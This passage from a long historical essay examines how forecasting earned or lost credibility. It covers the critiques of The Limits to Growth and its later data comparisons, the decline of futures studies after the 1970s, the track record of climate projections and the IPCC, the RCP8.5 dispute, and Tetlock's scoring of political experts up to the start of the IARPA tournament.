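Three of the original authors published a sequel in 1992, *Beyond the Limits*, with only small changes to the model. Nordhaus was more polite this time. In *Lethal Model 2* (1992), he warned that it would be reckless to dismiss environmental concerns out of hand, but argued that technology and markets could probably keep resource shortages from slowing growth much. He thought pollution, and governments' failure to make polluters pay for it, were more likely to cause trouble.

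Nordhaus also found an error in the sequel, which recommended a stable world with industrial output of $350 per person a year and described this as about the level of South Korea. South Korea's income per person was about $7,190. Dennis Meadows explained that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. By Nordhaus's calculation, this reduced the error from a factor of 58 to a factor of 11.

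The sequel is easier to check than the 1972 book because its main run gave clearer dates. In that run, food production per person peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40 per cent over three decades, while industrial production per person peaked around 2010 and then fell by about 4 per cent a year. In reality, the food available per person has risen by about a tenth since the mid-1990s, and industrial production per person was higher in the early 2020s than in 2010. The authors did not regard this run as a prediction either, but it was their picture of a world without major policy changes, and it was wrong within a few years.

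### Disagreements about values

Some of the argument was about growth and inequality rather than equations. The Sussex researchers accepted that physical limits existed, but did not share the MIT team's enthusiasm for zero growth. They thought poor countries urgently needed more economic and technical development. The Bariloche Foundation, an Argentine research institute, also objected that the model ignored inequality between countries, and built its own world model.

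The modelers could not use World3 to answer this objection because it contained only one average population. The Club of Rome had anticipated the problem, writing in its commentary that if rich countries proposed freezing the world economy as it was, poor countries would see this as "a final act of neocolonialism." The Club called for a fairer distribution of wealth, but no run of the model could show how countries might agree on one.

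Some Sussex researchers worried about the book's effect on its readers. Marie Jahoda, who chaired the project, feared that predictions of doom might paralyse politicians who could still solve urgent problems. Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute joined the debate in 1976 and argued that people had always overcome such difficulties. It placed the MIT team among the "convinced neo-Malthusians", a name taken from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply.

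These labels encouraged people to see the dispute as one between optimists and pessimists. But someone could have thought World3 was a poor model and still favoured strict pollution control, or thought it was a good one and still opposed limiting growth in poor countries.

### Comparing the runs with data

From the 2000s, several researchers compared World3's runs with what had happened. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner reported that data for 1970 to 2000 closely matched the standard run, and in 2014 reached a similar conclusion with newer data.

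*Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst 2020), a Harvard master's thesis that Turner supervised, used the 2004 version of the model. Branderhorst published the results in a journal in 2021 under the name Herrington. She compared data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution, with four runs of the model. She expected the standard run to fit best, but two others fitted better. One assumed doubled resources and ended in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumed very rapid technical progress and ended in a milder decline. The run in which the world stabilised fitted worst.

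All four runs fit the data closely, which Branderhorst called a testament to the model's accuracy. But the runs end very differently, so their close fit is little help in predicting which ending to expect. Branderhorst acknowledged that several variables diverged significantly only after 2020, and that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

Two forecasts might both have industrial output growing by 2 per cent a year, one until a collapse in 2030 and the other until 2100. If output does grow at that rate until 2020, both forecasts fit perfectly, and the fit gives no reason to prefer either. *The Limits to Growth* adjusted World3 to match growth between 1900 and 1970, so it is not very surprising that the model continued to match while growth continued. The fit does count against critics who said that the model bore no relation to reality. It also counts against the stabilised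 run, but mainly because governments never adopted the policies in it.

Some of the measurements were also rough. World3's pollution was an index of many long-lived substances, while Branderhorst used plastic and carbon dioxide. For resources, she had to rely on high and low expert estimates of how much remains. This is a serious problem because the amount of resources is what distinguishes the standard run from the one with doubled resources.

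In 2023 Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit modern data. The adjusted model again showed overshoot and collapse, with a turning point between 2024 and 2030. Industrial output stayed very close to the standard run, while pollution rose later but reached a much higher peak. Resilience's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* (2025) presents this result as support for the original warning. Nebel and colleagues cautioned that the model's relationships came from a period of growth and might change during a decline.

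Their work cannot confirm the model as a successful forecast would, because they chose the new parameters to fit the past. They also kept the structure that the Sussex group had criticised, which produces collapse very easily. They attributed the collapse to resource depletion, whereas in one of Branderhorst's two best-fitting runs, pollution caused it. People sometimes cite both studies as if they had confirmed the same forecast.

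### What the 2020s and 2030s can settle

The next few years will test the model much better, because the runs now differ. The 2023 version is the easiest to check, since it has a turning point by 2030. The expected fall had not begun by the end of 2025. World industrial production was still growing, and that year's cereal harvest was the largest on record. If both are still rising in the mid-2030s, that version will have failed, and the standard run will be very hard to defend.

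A fall in output would not by itself prove the model right. Industrial production fell sharply in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and recovered the next year. War or a financial crisis could cause a longer fall without any shortage of resources. In the standard run, industry declines because mining and energy take a growing share of investment. Researchers could check whether this share had been rising for years before the fall, and whether poorer ores and harder-to-reach fuels had caused the rise.

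The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s, mainly because people are having fewer children. In World3's standard run, population falls because more people die from lack of food and health care. A population peak would therefore be weak evidence for the model unless the death rate rose first.

Even clear results in the 2030s would not settle the broadest claim by Meadows and colleagues, that growth would end before 2100. Defenders could always turn to a model run that assumes more resources and produces a later collapse. But a model that can accommodate more dates is less useful to anyone deciding how urgently to act.

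### Influence after the criticism

World3 never gained the scientific standing its authors wanted. Hayes sympathised with the book's message but judged the model to be "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". He pointed out that the team never analysed how errors in the model's many constants affected the results. Climate modellers, by contrast, had spent decades collecting measurements and estimating their uncertainty. Forrester had written that the goal of testing a model was to give people enough confidence in it to change policy, and Hayes thought World3 had not yet achieved this.

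The book's public influence lasted much longer. Words such as "overshoot" still shape environmental debate, and British members of parliament formed a group on the limits to growth in 2016. At an event for the book's fiftieth anniversary, the environmental scientist Johan Rockström called Dennis Meadows the father of what became modern earth system modelling, according to the blogger eoinaldo's *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*. This was generous, because Forrester had invented the method and climate models had a separate history in physics, but it shows that some leading scientists still regard the project as an inspiration.

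The critics were influential too. MacNeil argues that the Sussex researchers brought their confidence in technology to the new field of innovation studies, which they helped to found and whose researchers have advised many governments. Later modellers increasingly represented technical progress explicitly in their equations. Nordhaus went on to build a model of the climate and the economy that also projected a century or more ahead, and won a Nobel prize in 2018 for his work on the economics of climate change.

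## Why futures studies lost standing after the mid-1970s

From the mid-1970s, scholars took less interest in futurology, and several of its institutes lost their funding or closed. Yet companies and international organisations went on using its methods, much as World3 kept a large public audience after many economists had dismissed it. A good explanation of the decline also has to account for this continued use.

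### What declined and what survived

According to Rejeski and Olson's *Has Futurism Failed?*, Michael Marien, who edited a review of books and articles about the future, estimated in the mid-2000s that about half as many such works were appearing as in the mid-1970s. Some of the drop may reflect a change of label, because by then many people writing about the long term used headings such as sustainable development.

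In the United States, public interest peaked later than scholarly interest. Rejeski and Olson put the high point in 1980, when a World Future Society conference set an attendance record that the society never broke. That year President Carter's government published *The Global 2000 Report*, a gloomy study of population, resources and the environment that sold 1.5 million copies.

| Body | What happened |
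|---|---|
| Futures Research Group, serving the US Congress | Had five analysts by 1975 and closed in the early 1980s |
| Max Planck Institute in Starnberg, West Germany | Closed in 1981, after its founder, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, had retired |
| Institute for Futures Research, successor to the Berlin Centre | Closed in 1981–82 |
| Society for Futures Issues, West Germany | Closed in 1981–82 |
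| Shell's scenario team | Still publishes scenarios |
| European Commission | Began annual foresight reports in 2020 |
| World Health Organization | Set up a foresight unit in 2020 |
| United Nations | Started a Futures Lab network in 2023 |

The evidence on universities is patchier. American colleges started dozens of futures courses and some degree programmes in the early 1970s. A few programmes survived, including those at Houston and Hawaii, but futures studies never became a standard department like economics or sociology. In *Intellectuals Melancholia*, a review of Andersson's book on the field, the sociologist Beckert (2021) writes that futurology faded from the 1980s, "losing any academic credibility it may have had".

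The decline was uneven across the field. Cuhls and colleagues note that forecasting of science and technology declined in the 1980s, while community groups and town planners kept using Jungk's future workshops. Companies took up futures methods more widely in the same decade, according to Farsight's *Futures By Democracy or Design?*. These companies mostly wanted help to survive and prosper, whereas the early futurists had hoped to guide whole societies.

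### Cold War money and a divided field

The field had split well before it declined, partly over who funded it. In the 1950s American foundations and officials wanted an intellectual alternative to Marxism, which offered a theory of where history was heading. The Congress for Cultural Freedom, an organisation of anti-communist intellectuals, held seminars for social scientists in Milan in 1955 and on Rhodes in 1956. At Rhodes, Bertrand de Jouvenel apparently met Waldemar Nielsen of the Ford Foundation, and Andersson traces the idea for Futuribles to their conversation.

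The Ford Foundation had chosen de Jouvenel for political reasons and wanted essays on how democracy might develop in particular countries, including India and Yugoslavia. It sent him to Poona to set up a second office and tried to open another in North Africa. But Ford had little control over what he wrote. He soon became more interested in how anyone could know the future at all, and by 1962 Ford's staff were complaining that he had strayed from the plan. According to Seefried, the foundation refused to renew the grant in 1966, a year before the money ran out. Ford turned to a more practical project, the East–West institute for systems analysis near Vienna.

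In 1967 press reports revealed that the CIA had secretly funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom. This embarrassed many intellectuals who had worked with the Congress, but it probably contributed little to futurology's decline, because several of the field's main institutions started the next year. Former members of the World Futures Studies Federation also told Andersson that the membership had not known about de Jouvenel's American connections.

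Robert Jungk objected to the open funding as well. After attending a conference at Yale in the mid-1960s, he told German newspaper readers that the American forecasters were like cowboys in a new Wild West. He feared they were trying to make events fit their science and might help bring about the war they were predicting.

Jungk and a fellow campaigner, James Wellesley-Wesley, had started planning an alternative at a peace conference in London in 1964. With Johan Galtung's help, it became Mankind 2000, a network that aimed to take the study of the future away from governments and experts. It held its first international conference in Oslo in 1967 (Andersson dates it to 1968). The conference volume contained the charge that the powerful had commissioned at least four-fifths of all futures work.

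That figure was probably a rough estimate, but the argument did not depend on the exact share, because whoever pays for a forecast can usually choose the question. A complaint in Jungk and Galtung's volume was that rich countries were defining the future for everyone, while most poor countries seemed to accept that theirs consisted of catching up. Critics also faulted users of the Delphi method for estimating the probability of nuclear war without questioning whether it was desirable. This was unfair to RAND's 1964 study, whose panel had also looked for ways to prevent a war.

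The World Futures Studies Federation grew out of Mankind 2000. Its founders met in 1972 in Bucharest, where Nicolae Ceaușescu's government paid for the congress and kept the guests under surveillance. Some of the most interesting Eastern thinkers could not come. A Czechoslovak group around the philosopher Radovan Richta had presented its work in Oslo, but after the Soviet invasion of 1968 its members could no longer take part in such meetings.

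The quarrel at the congress over the "s" in "futures" reflected pressure on the Eastern delegates. The Soviet futurist Igor Bestuzhev-Lada apparently faced threats of prison when he returned home. Farsight reports that the federation dropped the "s" from its name and restored it only in 1990. But the 1973 statutes, as Andersson quotes them, already have "Futures" in the name, so usage probably varied.

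The federation admitted people with every view of the future, including those whom the radicals called "establishment" futurologists, but the two camps gradually separated. Andersson says that the RAND group never belonged, and Seefried says that forecasters such as Herman Kahn withdrew.

The federation also did not represent the world as its founders had hoped. In 1980 it had 152 members from Europe, 71 from North America, and 30 each from Africa and Asia. Its scientific committee had turned down an invitation to meet in Tanzania in 1973 because it doubted that an African country could organise a conference. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, twice refused the federation a closer partnership on the grounds that it was not representative enough.

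The split damaged futurology's claim to be a science. By the mid-1970s, anyone who doubted the forecasters' methods could quote other futurists in support.

### Were the forecasters simply wrong?

Some forecasters did badly in the 1970s. Prognos, for example, had not expected the economic crisis. In the late 1970s Reimut Jochimsen, who had once run the planning department in Bonn, remarked that experience with longer-term forecasts was not exactly encouraging. Many people assume that futurists lost credibility because of such failures, above all because they did not foresee the oil embargo that Arab producers announced in October 1973.

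Other futures work looked better after the 1973 oil embargo. Shell's planners had described a similar price rise the year before. Many people also thought the shortage confirmed *The Limits to Growth*, although producers still had oil and were choosing not to sell it.

Prognos's later work is strong evidence against this explanation. In the late 1970s the West German cabinet wanted to know how new technology would affect employment. The research ministry invited twelve institutes to bid for the work, but not the Institute for Futures Research. It gave competing contracts to Ifo, an economic research institute, and to Prognos, working with a firm of consultants. Prognos even planned to include a Delphi survey. Officials were still willing to buy forecasts from a firm that had been badly wrong, and to accept one of futurology's methods, but they no longer turned to the futurologists.

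Hiring two institutes for the same job suggests that the ministry trusted any single forecast less than before. Prognos had also become more careful and now stated its assumptions at the start of its reports, but its failure to predict a recession had not ruined its reputation.

### Methods that nobody could check

Scientists had better reason to complain that futurists could not tell their good forecasts from their bad ones. Sackman had made this objection to Delphi in 1974, and it applied more widely. In the mid-1970s, Kahn forecast growing wealth for the whole world while Meadows and colleagues warned of collapse. They disagreed mostly about events decades away, and futurists had no accepted way to decide in the meantime who had the better argument.

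This helps explain why universities and companies behaved so differently. A company may find scenarios useful because they get its managers to discuss a danger they would rather ignore, and the planner's forecasting record hardly matters for that. A university deciding whether to appoint a professor of futures studies has more reason to ask what the field has found out.

It does not explain the timing, however. The long-range forecasts of 1964 were just as hard to check when newspapers were praising them.

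### Promises and bestsellers

Expectations had changed a great deal, largely because Helmer and other futurists had promised so much. Rejeski and Olson recall the young RAND analysts who went to work for US defense secretary Robert McNamara in the early 1960s. The analysts designed a short-lived budgeting system for the Pentagon. Enthusiasts then applied the same kind of analysis to poverty and run-down cities, which they found much harder to quantify than weapons.

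West German officials were similarly disappointed. In 1974 the research ministry set up a circle of experts to advise it on future research needs, partly through systems analysis. Two years later the official in charge wrote that the discussions had been fruitful, but that much of what the experts said probably also appeared in good newspapers. He recommended inviting fewer general systems analysts and more specialists. When Ossip Flechtheim asked the ministry to support the struggling Berlin Centre, perhaps as a national clearing house for ideas about the future, an official wrote on his letter that the country already had too many such bodies.

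Popular books raised the public's expectations. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), about people overwhelmed by rapid change, sold millions of copies. Toffler then wrote about the futurists themselves, and Andersson reports that his sensationalism annoyed them. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, but famines in that decade killed far fewer.

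It is harder to show that the bestsellers caused the decline. Toffler's next big success, *The Third Wave*, appeared in 1980, the same year as the record conference. If such books hurt the field's standing, they probably did so among scholars, who didn't want to share a field with them. Critics complained of "pop futurism" and of forecasts that suited their authors' politics too neatly, and one critic called Carter's report "globaloney".

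### The turn away from state planning

Political change in Washington contributed to the decline. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980 promising a smaller government, and his White House had little interest in *The Global 2000 Report*. The Futures Research Group closed soon afterwards. In 1989 a former director of Congress's clearinghouse on the future said that most people in the Reagan administration did not expect government to solve future problems, so they saw little need to think them through.

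The same explanation works badly for West Germany. Its ministries had lost patience with the Berlin Centre by 1973, under a chancellor who favoured planning, and they kept paying for long-range studies. In 1975 the research ministry hired Eduard Pestel, an engineer and member of the Club of Rome, to adapt a world model to West Germany. In one of his scenarios, unemployment rose from about one million to nearly four million in the early 1980s, then fell below one million as the population shrank. Actual unemployment reached about 2.3 million in 1983 and stayed close to two million for most of the decade. The ministry found the model thought-provoking but too incomplete to base policy on. Even so, Helmut Schmidt asked for a summary of it when he was chancellor, although he had obstructed the planners as finance minister.

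American futurists lost some important customers because of distrust of planning, but some governments that believed in markets and shared that distrust still found long-range studies useful. Britain's Conservatives started a national programme in 1994 to identify promising technologies, and Rejeski and Olson list similar exercises in countries from Norway to Kenya.

### The retreat from prediction

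Futurists became much more cautious. Seefried finds that from the mid-1970s they relied less on computer models and more on written scenarios and workshops, looked less far ahead, and claimed less objectivity. Some of the work turned into ordinary social research on the present, and some became a search for personal fulfilment. In the introduction to the English edition of her book, Seefried calls the more sober part of this change a "pragmatic turn" and describes it as a learning process.

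Beckert writes that by the 1980s futures studies had turned inward, and that individualistic libertarianism and science-fiction visions of civilisations in space had become popular in the field.

The retreat made recovery harder, though it can hardly have caused the disappointments, since it mostly followed them. Helping residents imagine a better neighbourhood may be valuable work, but it cannot build a reputation for accuracy. Meanwhile, specialists were taking over many subjects that futurists had popularised. In West Germany, new institutes for energy and the environment opened in 1977 and 1978, and a Max Planck Institute in Cologne became the main centre for research on planning.

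Rejeski and Olson also attribute the field's decline to the deaths of its most brilliant figures, such as the anthropologist Margaret Mead in 1978 and Kahn and the designer Buckminster Fuller in 1983. Every discipline loses its founders, but most of these people had made their names in other subjects, and futures studies had few departments in which to train successors.

### How the historians differ

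Seefried mainly blames futures research itself for its decline. In her account, confidence that experts could predict and steer the future began to fall around 1970, before the oil crisis. Researchers had promised to model whole societies but found the connections within them too complicated. Their own warnings of crisis then undermined the faith in progress that much of their work had rested on.

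Andersson gives more weight to political conflict over who should control the future. According to Beckert's summary of her book, the civil rights movement and the protests against the Vietnam War shattered the American belief that experts could plan society rationally. Daniel Bell, who saw the student revolt at Columbia University while teaching there, was deeply sceptical about rational progress in his 1973 book on post-industrial society. Jungk's rebellion against the forecasters was part of the same conflict.

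The disagreement comes partly from what each historian studied. Seefried worked closely with the files of West German ministries, where officials complained about unusable reports. Andersson followed international networks, whose members argued about power. Seefried's explanation is stronger for West Germany, because the officials who gave up on the futurists kept hiring other forecasters. In the United States, where the field's public prominence peaked as late as 1980, politics probably contributed more to the decline. Andersson and Keizer find both kinds of trouble in Sweden and the Netherlands, where governments struggled both to justify decisions about the distant future and to produce reliable knowledge about it.

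### Rescher's verdict

One of the harshest judgements of futurology came from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who had helped to build the field. His essay *A Fallen Branch from the Tree of Knowledge* (2023) is subtitled "The Failure of Futurology". In 1959, he and Olaf Helmer, then colleagues at RAND, published a paper on the "inexact sciences" in which they argued that researchers in subjects without precise laws could legitimately use expert judgement as evidence for predictions. This argument became the philosophical basis of the Delphi method.

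Rescher calls the boom of 1965 to 1975 a "bubble". He links it to the growth of an "Advice Establishment" of academics, technical experts and pundits who sat on government panels and commissions. If he is right, the field grew partly because governments wanted advice, whether or not predictions had improved. The word "bubble" suits the institutes and the many books better than the methods, since Delphi and scenarios both outlived the boom.

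In *Predicting the Future* (1998), Rescher argued that prediction works well in some subjects and badly in others. He thought scientific discoveries were especially hard to predict, because nobody can describe an idea before someone has had it.

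## Forecasts that kept their standing: climate projections and scored tournaments

Rescher's view that prediction works in some subjects but not others does not explain what a field must do to earn trust. Two kinds of forecasting gained authority despite facing doubts like those about futurology. Climate scientists have published computer projections of global warming since about 1970. Psychologists began scoring political experts' predictions in the 1980s and later ran tournaments in which thousands of people competed to forecast accurately.

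### How emissions become a temperature

The ground absorbs sunlight and gives off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide and some other gases absorb part of this radiation on its way to space. When people add more of these gases, the planet loses less energy than it receives, and it warms until the two balance again. Scientists call the imbalance caused by the added gases "radiative forcing" and measure it in watts per square metre. If the concentration of carbon dioxide rises from *C₀* to *C*, the forcing is about 5.35 × ln(*C/C₀*), or 3.7 watts for a doubling. When forcing grows slowly over decades, warming is roughly proportional to it:

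*warming = R × forcing / 3.7*

*R* is the warming reached when gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, puts its best estimate of *R* at 1.8°C. Carbon dioxide has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to 420 in the early 2020s. This rise gives a forcing of 2.2 watts and warming of about 1.1°C, not counting other gases, which add to the warming, or particles from burning coal, which reduce it.

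The hard part is *R*. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and changes in clouds can add to the warming or reduce it. Large climate models divide the air and oceans into a grid and calculate how heat, air and moisture move between its cells. Clouds are smaller than a cell, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas whose values they can adjust. Progress has been slow. In 1979 an American scientific panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021.

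Modellers test their work by hindcast, the check that Roger Revelle had asked for on Bell's commission. Tuning the models makes this test easier to pass. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020) that hindcasts are not always independent of the tuning, since modellers already know the temperatures they are trying to reproduce. World3 had the same weakness, but climate models can also be checked in other ways. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared, and weather services test similar equations of air and heat every day. Volcanic eruptions occasionally provide another test. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues predicted that its haze would cool the world by about half a degree, and temperatures fell by roughly that much the next year.

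### Many models, the same tasks

Since 1995, modelling groups around the world have run the same experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project and published the results. If two models are given the same emissions and project different rainfall for India, the difference must come from the models or from the natural variability they simulate. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because many of them share code and assumptions.

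*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the latest round. Energy and economics researchers write a few scenarios and use their own models to calculate the emissions and land use in each. Climate modellers then calculate how the planet responds. Each simulation takes so much computing that the groups can run only a handful of scenarios.

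This division of labour lets climate modellers estimate how much temperatures will rise if emissions follow a given path. When a projection misses, others can work out whether the error came from the assumed emissions or the modelled physics. World3 calculated population, industry and pollution together, so an error in one spread to the rest.

Because of this separation, all the new scenarios assume that climate change does no damage to the societies producing the emissions, which is hardest to believe in the scenarios with the most warming. The work is also slow. In the previous round, five years passed between the design of the scenarios and the last climate simulations, so the first years of the projected period were already over.

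### Testing the old projections

Hausfather's team searched for early papers that projected both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels. They found 11 papers with 14 projections, the oldest from 1970, and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports. They compared all 17 with measured temperatures from the year of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. William Nordhaus published one of the projections four years after his attack on World2.

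Hausfather and colleagues first compared projected and measured warming over time. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements, meaning that the 95 per cent range for the difference included zero. Four showed too much warming and three too little. They then compared the warming per unit of forcing, which largely removes the effect of errors in predicting emissions. By this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

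Hansen's 1988 projection to the US Senate shows why the second comparison matters. The scenario he thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. But it also assumed that forcing would grow 27 per cent faster than it did, mainly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons, which include the refrigerants that governments later phased out to protect the ozone layer. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to correct for this leaves an excess of about 21 per cent, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison.

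The team also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 by either measure. This was a fairly demanding test for the 1970s models because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades, so anyone who extended the recent trend would have missed the warming. World3's runs, by contrast, could match later data just because growth continued.

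The count of 14 out of 17 still needs some care. Five of the projections came from two papers by Hansen's group, so they are not independent. Several of the 1970s models succeeded partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which exaggerated the response, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. The test also covered only global average temperature, so it is little help in judging projections of regional rainfall.

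### The IPCC's reviews and vocabulary

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments agree on the scope of a report and nominate authors. Experts review one draft, and experts and governments review the next. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with each comment. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors and drew more than 78,000 comments. Line-by-line approval lets governments press for weaker wording, but also makes it awkward for them to dismiss a summary they have accepted.

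The authors must use fixed terms for probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, depending on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Readers can therefore follow a judgement from report to report. In 2001 the IPCC thought it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2013 it said it was "extremely likely" that humans had caused most of the warming since 1951.

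Readers can still misunderstand the IPCC's fixed terms for probability. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported that readers of IPCC sentences took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than 90 per cent. Fixed terms also do not make the probabilities right. Many IPCC statements concern causes, or conditions late in this century, so nobody can yet count how many of its "likely" outcomes have happened.

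Reviewers did not catch every error either. The 2007 report stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim with no sound scientific source. The IPCC admitted the mistake in 2010, and an outside review by the world's science academies led it to adopt a formal procedure for correcting errors.

### A worst case becomes "business as usual"

Emissions scenarios depend on politics, prices and inventions, so they are much closer to futurology than climate physics is. They also led to one of the most embarrassing disputes in climate science.

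In 2011 researchers published RCP8.5, a scenario named after its forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Its designers chose it from near the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy, according to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026). In the scenario, emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. But many scientists described it as "business as usual", which suggested that it was the most likely outcome. The paper attributes this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who produced the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

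In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Hausfather and Peters urged scientists to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the likely outcome. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), complaining that a newspaper article had already used Hausfather's argument to play down the need for rapid emissions cuts. Gavin Schmidt, in *BAU wow wow* (2020), accepted dropping the "business as usual" label but thought the change "not very substantive".

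The label did not affect the physics, as Schmidt said, but it mattered to anyone using the results, because a study of crop losses under RCP8.5 means something quite different if the scenario is a worst case. By 2022 an IPCC report had accepted the criticism, stating that high-end scenarios help researchers explore severe risks but should "not be presented" as typical business-as-usual projections (quoted in Climate Matters). The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* defends the scenario on similar grounds, as unlikely but useful for studying local impacts.

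Van Vuuren and colleagues now call emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. President Trump responded that the UN's top climate committee, the IPCC, had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck* that the IPCC had not admitted this.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. The new highest scenario produced 3.3°C of warming by 2100, against 4.7°C for RCP8.5's successor. If governments only kept their 2025 policies, warming would reach 2.9°C (range 2.2 to 3.9°C). Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between the old worst case and current policies to real progress. The rest of the gap exists because the old scenario was never likely.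 The 0.7°C is a rough estimate, since nobody can observe the world without those policies.

Readers also took Herman Kahn's scenarios for predictions. Climate researchers have changed the label, but they still do not say how likely each scenario is. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that probabilities would require subjective judgements on which researchers disagree. This is honest, but someone planning a sea wall still has to decide how much weight to give the highest scenario.

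### Attacks on the models

The test of the old projections is good evidence that models can predict global temperature, although opponents of climate policy have often argued that models are only approximations and so cannot predict anything. Five scientists known for disagreeing with mainstream climate research made a narrower criticism, which has more substance, in a report the US Department of Energy published in July 2025. They wrote that models generally run "hot", showing more warming than occurred in recent decades, and that estimates of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8 to 5.7°C.

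Some recent climate models overestimate how quickly the planet will warm. The IPCC had noticed this by 2021, and it combined the models with temperature records and other evidence instead of simply averaging them. The spread of results is therefore a good reason not to trust any single model, but not to ignore them all.

According to Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025), the report supported a plan to repeal the "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases. More than 80 contributors wrote a reply of over 430 pages, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*. Its organisers, Dessler and Kopp (2025), argued that the evidence of danger had only grown stronger since the original finding in 2009. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., in *Science is Not Team Sport*, praised the critics for replying quickly but thought the two documents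 together showed "how not to do scientific assessment".

Climate projection has kept its standing among scientists through such disputes. Its use in policy is much less secure, because a government that dislikes the conclusions can commission its own report.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

Politics has no equation like the one for carbon dioxide. In the 1980s, after hearing renowned experts on the Soviet Union contradict one another and ignore each other's arguments, the psychologist Philip Tetlock decided to score experts' forecasts. According to *The peculiar blindness of experts* (2019), he collected 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years of experience.

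The experts typically divided their confidence among three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75 per cent, above 3.25 per cent, or in between. This three-way split probably explains why other accounts of the study count only about 28,000 forecasts.

Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields or a simple rule that extended past rates of change. Statistical models did better than any group of people. Tetlock borrowed two names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to describe the experts. "Hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, were especially overconfident, while "foxes", who drew on many ideas, had modest but real skill.

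In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject journalists' frequent summary of the original study, that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. They add that accuracy fell as events became more distant, but that the study had no data on forecasts beyond five years and so did not show them to be useless.

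### How the Brier score works

To compare forecasters, researchers need a score that rewards honest probabilities, such as the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
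| 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a worse average than that is a bad sign.

Overstating or understating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80 per cent chance. Forecasting 80 per cent gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Forecasting either 100 or 60 per cent gives a worse expected score of 0.20.

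The score rewards knowledge as well as calibration. Someone who gives the long-run 30 per cent chance of rain every morning scores 0.21, while a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones will do better. But average scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because anyone can score well on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise.

### The IARPA competition

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting competition between five university-based teams. The teams answered the same questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italian prime minister before 2012. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped lead one team, the Good Judgment Project. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, it won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other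 teams after two years.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the project's first two years. The project began the first year with 2,246 volunteers and the second with 1,648. The volunteers forecast 199 events and could update their answers until a question closed. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days.

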